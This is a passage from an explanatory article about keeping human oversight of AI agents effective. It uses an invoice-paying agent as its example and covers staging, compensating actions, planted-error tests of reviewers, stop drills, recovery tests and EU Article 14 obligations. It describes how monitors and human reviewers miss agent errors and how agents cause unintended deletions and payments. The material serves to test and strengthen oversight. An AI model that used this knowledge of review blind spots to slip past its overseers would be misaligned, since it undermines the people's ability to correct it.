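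These projects had only 10 to 41 lines, so an unexpected deletion stands out. In the September case, the agent was supposed to delete 7,332 files, so the user's list would have been very long. A summary by folder would have helped, because nothing in the live project should have been deleted. The three cases that the agent accepted also depended on a person noticing the problem in a final review, which isn't guaranteed.

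Staging also reduced interruptions. In 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. It completed 99% of the tasks successfully with YoloFS and 98% without it.

The invoice agent could stage its work by writing draft ledger entries and a draft payment list for the clerk to accept together. The longer the drafts wait, the more likely somebody is to have changed the underlying records, so the system should check for conflicts when the clerk accepts the drafts.

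### Delayed sending and compensating actions

Emails and payments affect people outside the system, but the company can delay them. The invoice agent could put its emails in an outbox at 3 p.m., and the system could send them at 5, after the clerk's 4:30 check. Payments already wait until 9 the next morning. A delay has to cover every way of requesting an action, unlike Railway's original delay on deletions, which didn't cover requests from programs.

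Once the agent has sent an email or payment, the company needs a compensating action to correct it. If the agent paid $12,500 instead of $1,250, the company can ask the supplier to return the extra $11,250 or deduct it from later invoices. Adding a correcting entry to the ledger is usually better than deleting the original, because anyone reading the ledger later can see what happened.

Compensating actions can go wrong too. The supplier may refuse to return the money, and a badly worded correction can cause more confusion than the first email. Before giving the agent permission to take an irreversible action, the company should write down what would offset it, who would do that and how soon they would have to do it. If nobody can think of an acceptable answer, the action needs a check before it runs.

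The order of repairs also matters. If the agent has entered a false bank account, the clerk should first hold payments to that account, then correct the record, and only then email the supplier. If the clerk sends the email first, the next payment could still go to the forger.

### What undo cannot recover

An undo feature can't make people forget what they have read. Leaked secrets accounted for 17% of the 207 cases in the file-damage study. Replacing a leaked password stops further use of it but doesn't reverse anything a thief has already done with it. Other information can't be replaced. If the invoice agent sends one supplier's prices to a competitor, the company can ask the competitor to delete the email, but it can't check whether anyone has copied the figures.

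Controls on information therefore have to apply before the agent reads or sends it. YoloFS can ask the user before a command opens a sensitive file, and it refuses access if nobody answers in time. The invoice agent needs a supplier's records to write to that supplier, so the system could give it access to only one supplier's records at a time.

Restoring files also doesn't remove what the agent has already read. If a password has entered the conversation, the agent may repeat it in a later message. It is safer to replace the password and start a new conversation without it.

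People may also have acted on the agent's mistakes before anyone corrected them. A manager who saw the $12,500 in the ledger might have postponed another purchase, and won't know to reconsider just because someone corrects the entry. The company needs a record of who received the wrong figure so that somebody can contact them.

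## Testing whether people can intervene

Even if a stop button, an approval screen and a backup all work for the engineer who built them, a busy clerk may fail to notice a wrong payment, stop the agent or repair the ledger in time. Many companies depend on people for this kind of oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

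*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which includes noticing a problem and knowing the options, from intervention, which means having the opportunity, skill and resources to act. Someone can be good at one and unable to do the other, so a company should test both.

### Planting an error

A planted error is a harmless imitation of a dangerous action. The tester slips it into ordinary work to see whether the reviewer refuses it. Anthropic's experiment, in which the vendor swapped one approval request per tester, is a good model. For the invoice agent, the test could go like this:

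1. Choose the actions to imitate, starting with mistakes the agent has really made. Examples are a $12,500 payment for a $1,250 invoice, or an email to the wrong supplier.
2. Write a harmless twin for each one, such as a correct payment of a similar size to the same supplier. Wu and colleagues paired dangerous tasks with "safe twins" in this way.
3. Disconnect the planted requests from the bank and the mail system, so that no answer can cause harm.
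4. Insert them rarely, and late in a session.
5. Record the answer, the time spent reading and the reason for any refusal, then tell the clerk it was a test.

The timing of a planted error affects how often reviewers catch it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, some coding tasks contained a silent defect, which passed the available checks, while others visibly failed them. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The second group is very small, but the difference suggests that people relax quickly. A test that plants an error right after a real problem will probably overestimate how well reviewers catch errors.

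Asking reviewers how confident they feel cannot replace a test, because participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed a silent defect.

The team should report false refusals alongside the catch rate, since an overseer who refused everything would have a catch rate of 100%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example with AI models as the overseers. Showing them a detailed record of how the work was done reduced misses from 7 to 0 per 1,000 items, half of which were flawed, but raised false alarms from 195 to 300. The record is worth showing only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one item in 1,000 were flawed and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 15,000 times as bad.

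### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its reviewers catch more than 90% of planted errors. If their true catch rate were exactly 90%, the chance of catching n errors in a row would be 0.9^n, which is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29. So the company needs to plant at least 29 errors, and the reviewers need to catch them all. If they miss one, the company needs at least 46 errors in total, and if they miss two, 61.

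Smaller tests support weaker conclusions:

| Planted errors, all caught | Catch rate shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | Above 54% |
| 10 | Above 74% |
| 20 | Above 86% |
| 29 | Above 90% |
| 59 | Above 95% |

A small team can use five planted errors to discover that its review is bad, though not to prove that it is good. If the true catch rate were 90%, reviewers would miss three or more of the five less than 1% of the time. A team whose reviewers miss that many should fix the approval screen or add another control before it runs a larger test.

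If planted errors are as rare as real ones, it takes a long time to collect enough of them. At one planted error per 1,000 requests, 29 errors take 29,000 requests, or 290 working days for one clerk who answers 100 a day. Five clerks who each get one planted error every two weeks would reach 30 in 12 weeks, but the result would describe the team's average and wouldn't show that any one clerk catches 90%. Planting errors more often is quicker, but people miss more when errors are rare, so the team should treat the resulting catch rate as an optimistic estimate.

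The calculation also assumes that each planted error has the same chance of being caught. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved the silent defect 8% of the time in one task and 75% of the time in another. Catching 29 obvious errors would not show that reviewers can catch subtle ones, so the team should report results for each kind of error separately.

The same arithmetic applies to harmless twins. If reviewers refuse none of 29, the false refusal rate is probably below 10%, but a rate just under 10% could still mean many needless refusals a day. Refusals during ordinary work can provide more evidence if a second person checks whether each one was justified.

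### Testing people fairly

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, recommends a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test overseers. In one of its examples, a doctor has to spot a wrong insulin dose. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a false output in live use could lead to a real error.

People may concentrate harder when they know they are in a test environment, which would make the result less realistic. Planting a test payment in the live queue is defensible if the system guarantees that no money can move and the interruption itself can't hurt anyone. Otherwise the company should use a realistic copy and accept that limitation.

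Staff should know beforehand that planted errors exist, what the company records and who sees the records, but not when the errors will appear. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the data for performance evaluations, and that the tests are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once it becomes a target. A clerk whose bonus depended on catching planted errors would have a reason to refuse anything unusual. It is better to show people their own results privately and report only team totals to managers.

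A missed error should also lead to questions about the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns against making operators scapegoats. If an operator misses a critical alert, it recommends asking why the system sent more alerts than they could manage.

Reviewers can also learn to recognise the test. To make this harder, the team should send planted requests through the usual channel, name real suppliers in them and vary their timing. It should retire each request after use and regularly add new kinds. If clerks catch the familiar kinds but miss the new ones, they have probably learned to spot the tests rather than to review requests. The team should also tell clerks to treat a suspected test as real, since a clerk who approves an odd request because it looks like a test could be approving a real fraud.

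Even a well-disguised test can affect how people perform on the next one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They may have become better reviewers, or they may just have known by then that defects existed.

### Stop drills

A stop drill measures how long it takes to halt the agent and how much damage the agent does in the meantime. The tester runs the agent on a copy of the ledger, introduces a visible fault at an unannounced time, and records when the first sign appears, when the overseer notices it, when the overseer presses stop, and when the agent's last action takes effect.

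Suppose the invoice agent schedules a payment every 18 seconds and starts using the wrong currency at 2:10 p.m. The clerk notices at 2:16 and presses stop at 2:18, and the last payment goes through 30 seconds later. Of the roughly 28 wrong payments, the agent scheduled 20 before the clerk noticed, about 7 while the clerk worked out what was happening, and only 1 or 2 after the clerk pressed stop. A faster stop button would barely help, but an alert about the currency could prevent most of the wrong payments.

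In some drills, the tester should tell the clerk to stop the agent now. This tests the controls separately from how quickly the clerk notices a fault. Other drills should cover awkward conditions, such as a clerk who has only a phone, a frozen program, or a sub-agent that is still sending emails. "Full halt" means that nothing else takes effect, whatever the screen shows, so the tester has to check the bank's and mail system's records. Checking again after a restart and after the next scheduled job will show whether the work has resumed by itself.

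The team should compare the slowest drill, not the average, with the intervention window. By the same sample-size rule, if the team runs 29 realistic drills and all of them finish within the window, it can be 95% confident that more than 90% of similar drills would too.

### Restoring from undo

A backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete, unusable or, like the one PocketOS first restored, too old. A recovery test should therefore carry out a full restoration on a copy of the system:

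1. Save the starting state and let the agent make a known set of changes, some of them wrong.
2. Have a colleague make a few legitimate changes at the same time.
3. Ask someone who didn't build the system to undo the agent's errors, using only the written instructions.
4. Compare the result with what the records should contain.

The team should record how long it took before people could work again, how many wrong changes remained, and how many of the colleague's changes the restoration erased. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also recommends measuring the effects that restoration does not undo, and their cost. If the agent emailed a dummy supplier during the test, the person restoring the ledger should also have to find and carry out the planned compensating action.

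### What to track after release

Test results apply only to the system as it was when tested, and Chen and colleagues point out that models, tools and interfaces all drift after release. A team should repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes the model, adds a permission or redesigns the approval screen, and monitor a few measures between tests.

| Measure | Possible warning | Harmless explanation |
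|---|---|---|
| Approval requests per person per hour | A rise leaves less time for each one | More people are using the agent at busy times |
| Time spent reading each request | It falls, or stays the same for complex requests | The requests have become clearer |
| Interruptions by the user | A fall may mean that nobody is watching | The agent makes fewer mistakes |
| Reversals of the agent's work | A rise may mean that more errors get past review | People have learned to use undo |
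| Harm found later | A rise means that controls may be failing | The team is looking harder |

None of these measures is reliable alone. For example, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session between August and December 2025. Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so the fall probably doesn't mean that they had stopped paying attention.

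Reading time seems more useful than click counts. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they resolved it. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably separate the two groups, so there is little reason to monitor staff that way.

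The number of reversals and the amount of harm found depend on whether anyone checks. A weekly random sample of approved actions, checked thoroughly by someone who didn't approve them, gives a steadier figure than relying on complaints. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* notes, however, that sampling finds harm only after a decision has taken effect.

A high approval rate, like the 97% for Claude Code, can't replace these measures, because it depends on both the quality of the agent's requests and how well the reviewer judges them. If clerks approve 970 of 1,000 requests, the agent may have made 30 bad requests and the clerks caught them all, or it may have made 200 and the clerks missed 170. Or every request may have been fine, and the clerks refused 30 by mistake. According to an audit that TechDispatch cites, Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that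 assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Such a high rate is a reason to investigate how independent their judgement was, but isn't enough to determine it.

### What EU law covers

In the European Union, a company may eventually have to show that its oversight works. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. According to VDE, a German technical association, organisations using these systems must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and suspend use if risks arise.

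The article doesn't cover every agent. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes two groups of high-risk systems. One is stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The other is AI built into products that EU safety law regulates. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be covered, but one that pays suppliers is probably outside both groups. Another law firm, Arthur Cox, explains in its account of the Commission's draft guidelines that adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class.

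These obligations don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim of the delay was to have standards and guidelines ready before companies must comply.

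That guidance is still incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on how to comply. A draft European standard on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October. It includes clauses on reaction time, testing for automation bias, and bringing a system to a safe state. AESIA's guide is available now, but it isn't legally binding.

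### Turning Article 14 into tests

The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Each item suggests a test:

| What an overseer must be able to do | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | Show the overseer a mix of tasks and ask which ones the agent can't do reliably. Then plant anomalies in its work. |
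| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Plant wrong recommendations. In some cases, ask for the overseer's own judgement before showing the agent's. |
| Interpret the output correctly | Before approval, ask what will happen next, such as which account will receive the money. |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Ask the overseer to reject one result, replace another and reverse a third, without a manager's help. |
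| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Hold a stop drill, then check for half-finished work and jobs that are still running. |

Awareness of automation bias is the hardest item to test, because someone can explain the bias correctly and still approve a wrong recommendation. Planting errors in the recommendations tests whether people resist the bias, which is more useful but arguably goes beyond the wording of the law.

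Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A test could plant false matches and check that the second person can't see the first person's answer. If each person missed 30% of false matches independently, both would miss only 9%, but two people looking at the same poor photograph may well make the same mistake.

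Article 14 does not specify a catch rate or a maximum stopping time. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways an auditor could assess compliance without them. A checklist might ask whether overseers have had training and whether there is a stop button. It takes little effort, but a system can pass even if its overseers miss most errors. An experiment with real overseers measures whether they catch errors, but it takes time and expertise, and the result may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by adding an experiment when the checklist result is unclear. For a system that can do serious harm, it would be safer to require at least a small experiment every time, since a clear checklist result can still be wrong.

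### Should the law require approval of every action?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The evidence on catch rates supports part of this argument, because requiring more approvals could make people review each one less carefully.

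Companies gain from removing checks, so they arguably shouldn't be the only ones to decide which checks are useful. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. That may partly reflect who chooses auto mode, but it is also a selling point for less human approval. Staff can't always resist the pressure to put their company first. TechDispatch describes an EU study of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals, who tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

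AESIA comes closer to supporting mandatory approval. It says that in high-risk uses, a person usually needs to validate each action, even when there are many, because some effects on people's rights are hard to reverse. That makes sense for a doctor approving an insulin dose or an official deciding on a family's benefits, but it makes less sense for every file an agent opens while preparing the decision.

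Article 14 allows both approaches, since it requires oversight in proportion to the risk and, apart from the biometric rule, doesn't require people to approve individual actions. But Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

A better rule would require approval for decisions that could seriously and irreversibly affect someone. For other decisions, it would require test results showing catch rates, false refusals, stopping times and failed recoveries. A company that wanted to replace approvals with an automatic reviewer would have to show that the new arrangement did at least as well. Outside auditors should choose the errors planted in the tests, because a company that writes its own test can make it easy to pass.
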